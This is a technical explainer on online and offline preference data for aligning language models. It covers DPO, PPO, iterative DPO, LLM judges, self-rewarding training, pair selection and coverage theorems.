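# Online and offline preference data in language-model alignment

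## What online and offline preference data are

Preference data are records of which of two responses to the same prompt a judge preferred. A language model writes both responses, and developers use many thousands of these pairs to train a model toward the kind of response judges prefer. The data are offline if collection ends before training starts, and online if collection continues during training, using responses from the current version of the model. Online training has performed better in most comparisons, but it costs more because new responses have to be generated and labeled as the model changes. Its advantage is hard to explain, partly because researchers use "online" to mean several different things.

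### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, but not necessarily to answer questions well. Developers therefore use supervised fine-tuning to train the model to reproduce good responses to the kinds of prompts users send. Preference training follows. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and treat it as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ are the model's parameters. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the policy should not drift too far from it during training.

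People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. A preference pair records one such comparison as a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The judge may be a person, a prompted language model or a reward model, which is a separate network that scores responses.

Turning choices into a training signal takes an assumption about how choices relate to quality. Nearly everyone in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$, the reward, and makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between two scores:

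$$P(\text{first response chosen}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the hidden scores of the first and second responses, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the scores are equal, the judge picks each response half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being picked, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap between scores.

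The model is a simplification. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Nash Optimization* that a single score per response cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) call the assumption unreasonable for labels pooled from many raters but, like most researchers, adopt it for most of their analysis.

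### Reward models and PPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model $r_\phi$, typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. Fitting means choosing the parameters $\phi$ that make the observed choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula, which amounts to minimizing

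$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

They then train the policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

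This is the KL-regularized objective. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that distance. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

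Text consists of discrete tokens, so a developer cannot directly differentiate the reward model's score through the sampling step. The standard solution is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model and subtracts $\beta(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ from each score. Another network, the value function, predicts how much reward a partly written response will earn. PPO makes tokens more probable where the outcome was better than predicted and less probable where it was worse, and a clipping rule limits how far one batch of samples can push the policy. It then samples new responses and repeats the process. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that PPO often makes several updates before the generating model receives the new weights,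 so even this method trains on text from a slightly outdated policy.

### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) goes after the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward function $r$, the policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

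In words, the best policy takes the reference policy and multiplies up the probability of each response according to its reward. The factor $Z(x)$ rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is out of the question in practice. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_r(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

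The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains for each response contains nothing but the policy and the reference policy:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is the reward that the policy implies for the response. Maximizing the probability of the observed choices then gives the DPO loss:

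$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the implied reward $\hat r_\theta$ in place of the score. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often miss that DPO does fit a reward model, which is the policy itself. With $\beta = 0.1$, training must shift the odds between the two responses by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, for the policy to imply a 73% preference for the chosen response. Over a response of 200 tokens, that is roughly 5% per token.

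Each pair changes the policy most when the policy's implied ranking of it is most wrong. However, the loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, and Lambert describes training runs that lower the probability of both, with the rejected one falling further. The lost probability moves to other responses, which the dataset may not contain.

The DPO loss does not depend on where $y_w$ and $y_l$ came from or when they were generated. DPO can therefore train on comparisons collected years ago or on pairs just sampled from the policy, whereas PPO requires samples from the policy. This lets researchers use DPO to compare the two kinds of data without changing the algorithm.

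### Online, on-policy and the cases in between

Describing preference data requires saying where the responses came from and whether the dataset is fixed. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats these as related but separate distinctions. Data are on-policy if the responses come from the policy that the next update will change, and off-policy if they come from anywhere else, such as another model, a person or an older version of the same policy. Data are offline if the pairs are final before training starts, and online if new pairs keep arriving from the current or a recent policy.

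Iterative DPO falls between the two. The developer samples responses from the latest policy, gets them labelled, runs DPO on the whole batch, and repeats the process with the updated policy. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the whole range with one parameter, $s$, the number of policy updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Fully online DPO has $s = 1$, and offline DPO has $s = \infty$ because the generating model is matched to the policy only once, before training. They call everything in between semi-online and try values of 5, 10 and 100.

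Suppose a developer samples two responses per prompt from the fine-tuned model, has people label them, and then runs DPO on this dataset, starting from the same model. Rafailov and colleagues give this as the general DPO recipe. The dataset is offline because it is fixed before training. At the first training step it is also on-policy, because the policy is still the model that wrote the responses. After some hundreds of updates, the same pairs are off-policy because the policy would now write different responses.

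Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, distinguish two mismatches between the stored responses and the policy being trained. An initial shift exists if the responses came from a different model than the one that starts training. A gradual shift develops as training changes the policy. Sampling the dataset from the starting model removes the initial shift. When the model that produced the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues narrow the initial shift by first fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Neither step addresses the gradual shift, because the policy still learns from text typical of its starting point, while users will see text from the final policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) links this mismatch to falling quality late in training.

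The initial shift can be large with public datasets, whose responses usually come from a mix of other models. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) tested this on 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of this kind. The starting models gave their own responses a higher probability than the dataset's responses in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. These percentages don't measure how much higher the probability was.

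Researchers define "online," "offline" and "on-policy" differently. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) counts responses from the fine-tuned starting model as on-policy, no matter how far training has moved since. In its toy experiments, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) uses pairs sampled once from the starting model and kept as the offline condition. *BPO* (2024) defines on-policy learning as a special case of online learning, so a closed dataset could never qualify. Rosset and colleagues call their method "batched on-policy" but concede in a footnote that this is an "abuse of terminology," since they collect data in large batches and include responses from a stronger teacher model. Kim, Yun and colleagues similarly note in a footnote to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) that such methods are, strictly speaking,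 only partially online.

*Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that some researchers class RLHF with a fixed reward model as offline, even though PPO continually samples new responses. They argue that a fixed reward model cannot stand in for the real environment in which the policy will be used. This argument has some merit, but the survey counts RLHF as online for simplicity.

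### Three things that can be fresh or added

Consider what is new in a PPO step. The responses are, since the policy has just written them. No person has looked at them, though. The score comes from a network that learned everything it knows about human preferences from older comparisons. "Online" can thus refer to any of three ingredients:

- fresh responses, which the current policy has written;
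- fresh labels, meaning new verdicts on those responses from the true judge, whose preferences the training is supposed to satisfy (in most applications people, in many experiments a large model that stands in for them);
- a separate reward model, which can score any response, old or new, without asking the true judge again.

Four common set-ups combine them differently.

| Set-up | Responses | Labels from the true judge | Separate reward model |
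|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored pairs | All from before training | All from before training | None |
| Iterative DPO with a fixed reward model | New in each round | All from before training | Yes; it ranks the new responses |
| PPO with a fixed reward model | New at nearly every update | All from before training | Yes; it scores the new responses |
| Repeated rounds of human labelling | New in each round | New in each round | Optional; if present, developers can refit it to the new labels |

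The last row describes online RLHF, in which annotators label new batches of outputs from the updated model. Large laboratories do this, and Kim and colleagues cite work by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) and Touvron and colleagues at Meta (2023) as examples. Researchers outside those laboratories rarely do it because it is expensive and slow.

Guo and colleagues drew up a similar table in 2024, with columns for the reward model, on-policy generation and online feedback. They classify iterative DPO as using online feedback, although that feedback comes only from a reward model. They add that this reward model suffers from distribution shift, because it is trained on one set of responses and scores another. In their own method, a prompted language model labels each new pair directly, without a reward model. These labels are fresh in the strict sense only if that language model is the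 judge whose preferences count. If the aim is to please people, the language model is another stand-in for them, though it may have learned things about human taste that the stored comparisons never recorded.

This distinction affects which settings a result applies to. In the toy experiments of *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, the true reward is known, so the online version of the paper's pairwise method gets correct labels for its new responses. Kim and colleagues likewise assume a judge who labels every new pair according to the true preferences. Their proofs therefore apply to the last row of the table, and they extend to a fixed reward model only as far as that model matches the true preferences.

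### Why the advantage of online training is a puzzle

Two teams could start with the same file of human comparisons and collect no more. One runs DPO on the file. The other fits a reward model to it, then runs PPO or iterative DPO against that reward model. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, stress how much the second team's setup differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. A program learning a game by playing gets a true score each time, so it naturally gains from playing, but the second team's language model gets only the reward model's estimate.

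Swamy and colleagues make this point more precise with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. By this theorem, processing a dataset cannot add information about whatever produced it. The reward model is derived from the comparisons, so it holds no more information about human preferences than they do, and may hold less. Sampling from the policy adds no such information either, because no human is involved. Swamy and colleagues therefore describe every label in the second team's training as "imputed" from the old data.

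They also prove the stronger result that DPO and the two-stage method end at the same policy under three conditions: the reward model can express exactly the reward functions that a policy can express through its log-probabilities, the language model can represent the optimal policies, and optimization is perfect. This holds however few pairs there are and however badly they cover the space of good answers, so in theory the second team gains nothing from its extra stage.

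Online training tends to outperform offline training in experiments. Tang and colleagues found it ahead on four public datasets when they kept the loss function the same and changed the source of responses. Swamy and colleagues also kept the starting model, human labels and number of updates the same, and still found a gap on a summarization task. Comparisons of DPO and PPO are more mixed. Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2023 that DPO matched or beat PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, while Lambert, reviewing several later reports, places DPO "a hair behind".

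Only the middle rows of the table are puzzling. Repeated human labelling adds new information about human preferences in every round, so its benefit needs no special explanation. The same is true of a reward model trained on a larger or better set of comparisons than DPO received. In many published results where online training wins, it also had an advantage of this kind.

In the remaining cases, the argument is weakest where it moves from information to learning. The inequality limits the information in the comparisons, but it does not guarantee that a particular training run will extract that information. Similarly, a Sudoku with enough clues has only one solution, but it still has to be solved (Swamy and colleagues use this analogy for one explanation, which they go on to doubt). Real training runs also do not meet the conditions of the equivalence proof, especially perfect optimization.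 Researchers disagree about which departure from these conditions matters. Tang and colleagues emphasize sampling from the current policy, while Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, points to the explicit preference model that iterative DPO introduces.

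## How fresh preference pairs are generated and labelled

To make a fresh preference pair, a developer samples several responses to a prompt from the current policy, has a judge score or compare them, and picks two for training. The judge and the rule for picking both affect what the policy learns, so any gain attributed to online data also depends on them.

### One round of iterative DPO

In Zhang's account, iterative DPO with a reward model $r_\phi$ as the labeller runs as follows:

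1. Fit $r_\phi$ to the stored pairs and take the fine-tuned model as the first policy, $\pi_0$.
2. Draw a batch of prompts.
3. For each prompt, sample $K$ responses from the current policy $\pi_t$.
4. Score every response with $r_\phi$.
5. Keep the highest-scoring response as $y_w$ and the lowest as $y_l$. Drop the prompt if they tie.
6. Run DPO on these pairs to get $\pi_{t+1}$.
7. Go back to step 2 with $\pi_{t+1}$.

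If a person or a prompted language model does the labelling, step 1 needs no reward model.

Recipes differ in where the prompts come from. Zhang splits one prompt set into one part per round, so the policy sees each prompt once. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a separate, fixed model to write new prompts in the style of a small human-written set. The sampling in step 3 has to be random enough for the $K$ responses to differ, because the judge has little basis for choosing between near-copies.

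Step 6 does not specify which model each round starts from. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a small model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and then ran several rounds of DPO. They always marked the latest model's response as chosen and the original model's as rejected. When each round continued from the previous one, the trait tended to grow, in some runs to an extreme. When each round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. In the continuing runs, the previous checkpoint also served as the reference policy, so $\beta$ limited how far the model moved in each round but not its total drift. No judge checked quality, so the experiment is a worst case for labels that favour the policy's own habits.

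### Human raters and reward models

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, note that a human label often costs much more than generating another response, and that developers tend to send comparisons out in batches because coordinating annotators is costly. A policy that keeps training while a batch is being labelled will have changed by the time the labels arrive.

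Raters also make mistakes, especially when two responses are close in quality. Adding raters reduces random errors. If three people judge independently and each is right 76% of the time, their majority is right about 85% of the time, at three times the price. Voting does not correct errors that the raters share, such as a preference for longer answers.

A reward model needs much less compute because it scores a response without generating text. Its errors are more systematic because the new responses differ from those it was trained on. Step 5 makes this worse by discarding the size of the score gap, so a response is labelled "chosen" whether it scored slightly higher than the other or much higher.

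Zhang tested how much label errors matter by flipping some of the labels in the stored data, with a large reward model as the simulated judge. Each win rate below is the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the dataset's chosen responses.

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO, third round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 54.4% |
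| 45% | 37.6% | 11.3% |

With 45% of the labels wrong, the iterative policy, which trained on fresh responses, ended with a much lower true reward than it started with. Offline DPO learned little from such noisy labels, but it did not lower true reward nearly as much. This may be because random flips partly cancel out across a dataset, whereas a bad reward model repeats the same mistakes on every new batch. This is an extreme case, since labels that are 45% wrong are close to coin flips.

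### Language models as judges

A prompted language model can compare two responses or score one at a time. It takes more compute than a reward model of the same size if it writes out its reasoning, but it needs no preference training. Guo and colleagues used one to label new pairs throughout training. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler use. The developers sampled four responses per prompt from the fine-tuned model, scored them with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. This procedure matches steps 2 to 5, but the developers ran it only once, before DPO began, so the dataset is offline.

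A model that compares two responses may favour the one shown first, which is called position bias. The usual remedy is to run the comparison twice, with the order swapped. Yuan and colleagues did this when they used GPT-4 to evaluate their models, and counted disagreements as ties. The same check works for training pairs, though it doubles the number of calls and leaves some prompts without a usable pair.

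Scoring responses one at a time avoids the order problem, but the same model can give the same response different scores on different tries. Yuan and colleagues therefore averaged three sampled scores for each response. Scores can also bunch together. When the team built examples to teach the model to judge, so many responses scored 4 out of 5 that they discarded some of those examples. The wording of the scoring prompt also matters a great deal. The model's rankings agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when the prompt asked it to add a point for each of five qualities, but on only 26.6% when the prompt asked it to pick from five described quality levels.

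Length bias is harder to remove. If a judge prefers longer answers, the policy learns to write them, and the next round's candidates are longer still. The LLM-jp-4 developers excluded pairs in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. But pairs with smaller differences pass this filter, so a judge that consistently prefers answers that are 20% longer will still teach the policy to write more.

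*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) adds that these judges can favour models similar to themselves and sometimes invent evaluation criteria. This favouritism is a particular problem if related models label the training pairs and grade the final policy, because the same error then inflates both the training signal and the reported result.

### Self-rewarding training

Yuan and colleagues had the policy judge its own responses. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score a response. In each round, the model wrote four responses per prompt and scored them on a five-point scale. They then trained it with DPO on pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt. The first round of DPO used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

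Both rounds improved the model. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the model from the first round won 55.5% against the starting model and lost 11.7%. The second round brought a similar gain, with the new model winning 47.7% of comparisons against the first-round model and losing 12.5%. The researchers' own blind evaluation on 50 instructions showed the same trend.

Self-training also made the model a slightly better judge. Its agreement with held-out human rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4% after the first round and 81.7% after the second. Most of its judging skill came from human data. Training on scoring examples, which the researchers had filtered to match human rankings, had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. The average response also became 2.3 times as long over the two rounds, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the apparent improvement.

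Mathematics and logical reasoning improved less. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly on mathematics, which makes sense because a model that can't solve a problem will often fail to spot a wrong solution to it. The paper's method has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

How can a model learn from its own verdicts at all? *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a stripped-down version in which the reward is the log-probability that the policy gives its own response. Putting that reward into the formula for the best policy, with the current policy as the reference, gives

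$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, one round changes the probabilities of two responses from 60% and 40% to 69% and 31%. The response that was already more probable becomes more so. This is useful if the policy usually gives good answers higher probability but only sometimes produces them, and harmful if the more probable answers are wrong. A model that scores responses through a written prompt can do somewhat better, because it may give a high score to a good answer that it rarely generates.

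### Relabelling stored responses

Stored pairs can be relabelled without generating new responses. Zhang's method, DP3O, fits a reward model to the stored pairs and then uses it to give them soft labels. These are probabilities rather than a record of which response was chosen, so the policy learns less from pairs whose responses the reward model scores similarly. If the reward model gives the chosen response a 60% chance of being better, the training target might be 80%, halfway between that estimate and the original label of 100%.

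In Zhang's test without label noise, relabelling raised the average win rate from offline DPO's 63.3% to 68.0%, about halfway to iterative DPO's 72.7%. Training took 1.55 hours, compared with 0.92 for DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO. Relabelling is attractive when generation is the bottleneck, but it exposes the policy only to mistakes that are already in the stored text.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that extra DPO rounds that reused the same preference pairs with an updated reference policy did worse than rounds with improved responses.

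One can also refresh only half of each pair. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) kept a fixed set of strong chosen responses and sampled the rejected ones from the current policy. They prove that, for small $\beta$, training on these pairs is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The two methods also performed similarly in their experiments. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the half-fresh pairs gave a length-corrected win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning on the same chosen responses.

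### Why keep the best and the worst?

Suppose that the true rewards of a policy's responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Two random responses then differ by 1.13 on average, while the best and worst of five differ by 2.33. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge would correctly label about 73% of the random pairs and 89% of the best-and-worst pairs, averaged over the gaps that occur across prompts. The chosen response is also better in the second case, since the best of five averages 1.16 above the mean reward, compared with 0.56 for the better of two.

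The calculation assumes that responses are ranked by their true rewards, but a reward model ranks them by its own scores. If these scores are also normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.7 with the true rewards, a pair whose scores differ by 2.33 differs by only 1.63 in true reward on average.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that more samples do not always help, contrary to what this simple model predicts. They increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 and trained on the samples with the highest and lowest reward-model scores. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the trained policy got steadily worse as the number grew, and with three other models the results fluctuated or eventually fell.

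They then took 200 responses per prompt, picked seven points along the range of scores, and trained a policy on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best results usually came from pairing a chosen response about two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected one about two below. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about three points more than the conventional pairing. The win rate fell to 34.6% when the chosen response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one was one above.

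The worst of 200 responses may be too easy to reject. Training on pairs of the best and worst responses gave the lowest loss but not the best policies, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting. Their recipe pairs the best of all the samples with the worst of only five. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for the point two standard deviations below the mean score, although under a normal distribution it averages only 1.16 below. The exact position probably matters less than avoiding the extreme tail.

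Pan and colleagues found that most of the benefit comes from the quality of the chosen response. They ranked five responses per prompt by reward-model score and varied one side of the pair at a time. When the rejected response was always the worst of the five, improving the chosen response from low quality to the best raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best, replacing the worst rejected response with a high-quality one lowered the win rate only from 36.5% to 33.6%. Pairing the best response with the worst therefore seems to work mainly by giving the model better responses to imitate.

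The rule also discards nine of the ten possible pairs among five responses, leaving the policy no examples of how a good answer differs from a slightly better one. If a person labels the remaining pair, the label can provide little information. A verdict that is 91% predictable beforehand carries at most 0.43 bits of information, compared with 0.80 bits for one that is 76% predictable.

### Which pairs are worth a human label

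Han and colleagues start from this problem of scarce labels. They propose generating many responses from the reference policy and paying people to compare only the most informative pairs. To define "informative", they ask how the policy's implied reward gap for a pair would change with each of its parameters. This gives a vector $g$ for each pair, and the average of $g g^\top$ over the selected pairs is a matrix $\Sigma$. After DPO on $n$ labels, and given enough of them, the policy's shortfall from the best possible value of the KL-regularized objective is, with high probability, at most

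$$\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $I$ measures how strongly each direction in parameter space affects the policy's output, and $\Sigma^{\dagger}$ is a generalized inverse of $\Sigma$. The trace is large when the labels give little information about directions that strongly affect the policy's output. Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no method that learns from the same labels can improve on this by more than a constant factor on average.

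In the simplest version of the model, $g$ is proportional to the difference between the two responses' features, so two answers of similar quality can make an informative pair if their content differs, but near-duplicates never do. The best-and-worst rule selects pairs by reward alone and doesn't account for differences in content. The ideal selection depends on the optimal policy, which isn't available yet, so Han and colleagues use the reference policy instead.

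They tested the method on GPT-2-large, which they trained to write positive film reviews using only 175 labelled pairs. Choosing the pairs by their criterion gave more reward for the same KL divergence than choosing them arbitrarily. The method also beat arbitrary selection on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, when selecting 80,400 and 96,480 of the 160,800 pairs. Arbitrary selection is a fairly weak baseline, and neither test included the best-and-worst rule. The method also chooses all its pairs before any are labelled, whereas adaptive methods such as those in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) use each batch of labels to choose the next pairs.

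### Counting generations and labels

Sampling five responses for each of 60,000 prompts produces 300,000 responses. With one training pair per prompt, DPO trains on 120,000 of them and discards the rest. The cost of labelling depends on which judge is used.

| Source of the 60,000 pairs | New responses | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs, reused | 0 | 0 |
| Stored pairs, relabelled by a reward model | 0 | 120,000 scores |
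| Two samples, compared by a person | 120,000 | 60,000 human verdicts |
| Five samples, scored by a reward model | 300,000 | 300,000 scores |
| Five samples, each scored three times by a language model | 300,000 | 900,000 scores |
| Five samples, all pairs compared in both orders by a language model | 300,000 | 1,200,000 verdicts |

People would need about six comparisons per prompt to find the best and worst of five responses, even if they never contradicted themselves. For 60,000 prompts, that is 360,000 human judgments, so recipes that sample many responses per prompt nearly always use an automatic judge.

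Splitting the prompts across three rounds leaves these totals unchanged, while using every prompt in every round triples them. Sampling more responses per prompt also raises the totals. With 60,000 prompts, 16 responses each come to 960,000, and Xiao and colleagues' 200 each would come to 12 million. *BEACON* (2025) reduces the number of responses by sampling three first and then determining whether to continue, up to a maximum of 16.

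Stored pairs also save money when a developer does several training runs. To try ten values of $\beta$, the developer can use the same file ten times. With iterative DPO, the ten policies diverge after the first round, so each then needs its own responses and labels.

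## Mathematical results on what stored data can and cannot teach

Suppose a language model can give only three responses to a certain prompt. The reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, and the stored data consists entirely of comparisons in which A beat B. The reference policy almost never writes C, so no judge has compared it with anything. With $\beta = 1$, DPO cannot tell the two trained policies in this table apart:

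| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0 |
| A-heavy | 0.97 | 0.0194 | 0.0106 | 0.020 | 0.58 |
| C-heavy | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.949 | 0.020 | 4.20 |

Both trained policies make A 50 times as likely as B. The DPO loss here depends on the policies only through this ratio, so their losses are equal for any $\beta$. But a user of the C-heavy policy would nearly always get a response that no judge has seen.

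The developer can detect the difference by sampling new responses from the policy. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. The C-heavy policy produces C 95% of the time, and the log-ratio for C is 4.55, so a few samples are enough to reveal the drift. The developer doesn't need a judge, because both probabilities can be computed from the models.

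The samples don't show whether C is good. Both trained policies imply that A's reward exceeds B's by 3.89. If so, the C-heavy policy is better on the KL-regularized objective only if C's reward exceeds A's by about 3.8. A judge would then have to prefer C to A about 98% of the time, and the data contain no evidence of such a strong preference.

With three responses, a developer could also notice that A and B had both lost probability and infer that the third had gained it. In a real model, the stored responses are a tiny share of everything the policy might write, so a developer who sees their probability fall can't tell which other responses gained it.

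### Global and partial coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this weakness into a theorem about coverage. They assume that the stored responses come from the reference policy. Global coverage then means that some constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

for every policy $\pi$, every prompt and every response. In the example $C_{\text{glo}}$ is 100, because a policy that always answers C makes it 100 times as likely as the reference policy does. For real text the constant is absurdly large. A 200-token response in which every token had a probability of one half would have a probability of about $10^{-60}$, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ would be at least $10^{60}$.

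Partial coverage requires the same inequality only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. If that limit is 0.58, no policy within it can give C a probability above about 25%, so the constant falls from 100 to about 25.

Suppose that DPO's implied reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on responses from the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that, under global coverage, DPO's shortfall from the best value of the KL-regularized objective is at most proportional to $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. They also prove that there is no guarantee without global coverage. Their counterexample also has three responses, but the reference policy gives C a probability of zero. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the implied rewards of A and B are both too low by 0.1, each of these responses has only $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of its proper probability. The remaining 63% goes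 to C, which makes the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite.

The two-stage method does better with the same stored data and the same error. Its shortfall is at most proportional to $C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C_{\text{KL}}$ is the smaller, partial-coverage constant. The proof assumes that reward-model scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$ and that policy training applies the KL penalty to fresh samples. Together these conditions keep the final policy's KL divergence at or below $2R'/\beta$. In the example with $\beta = 1$, if scores stay between −2 and 2 and the reward model scores A 3.89 above B, it cannot score C far above A. The best policy for such a reward model gives C a probability of about 2% at most.

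This result is relevant to the same-data puzzle because the reward model learns from the stored comparisons, without new labels. It is consistent with Swamy and colleagues' proof that DPO and the two-stage method end at the same policy, because that proof requires a reward model that can express every reward a policy can imply, and a limit on the scores rules out the extreme rewards.

Song and colleagues concede that their counterexample would also defeat the two-stage method if the reward model could give C an unlimited score, but they consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalize scores. They also show that DPO would get the same guarantee if one first removed every policy whose KL divergence exceeded $2R'/\beta$. So the benefit comes from restraining the policy on responses outside the data, and a separate reward model is one way to do that.

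The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a terrible policy can fit the stored data, but it does not show whether DPO, which starts from the reference policy and takes small steps, would find that policy. The guarantee for the two-stage method can also be weak. With scores between −2 and 2 and $\beta = 0.1$, it permits a KL divergence of 40, and a policy that far from the reference can make some responses enormously more likely.

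### HyPO: fresh responses without labels

Nobody can list all policies and delete the ones that have drifted too far, so Song and colleagues replaced this step with a penalty. Their method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{stored pairs}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At each step, the developer computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs, samples new responses from the current policy, estimates the KL term from those responses, and updates the policy using both the loss and the KL estimate. In the example, even $\lambda = 0.01$ is enough to distinguish the policies, with a total loss of 0.026 for the A-heavy policy and 0.062 for the C-heavy one.

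HyPO adds only fresh responses, with no reward model, value network or new labels. This makes it an unusually clean test of the effect of fresh responses.

Song and colleagues trained Pythia models on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, and used GPT-4 to judge the results. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 46.4%, compared with 42.2% for DPO, and a KL divergence of 27.1, compared with 44.9. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO's win rate was 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and its KL divergence was 49.0, compared with 69.0. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did when they trained the larger model for five epochs instead of one.

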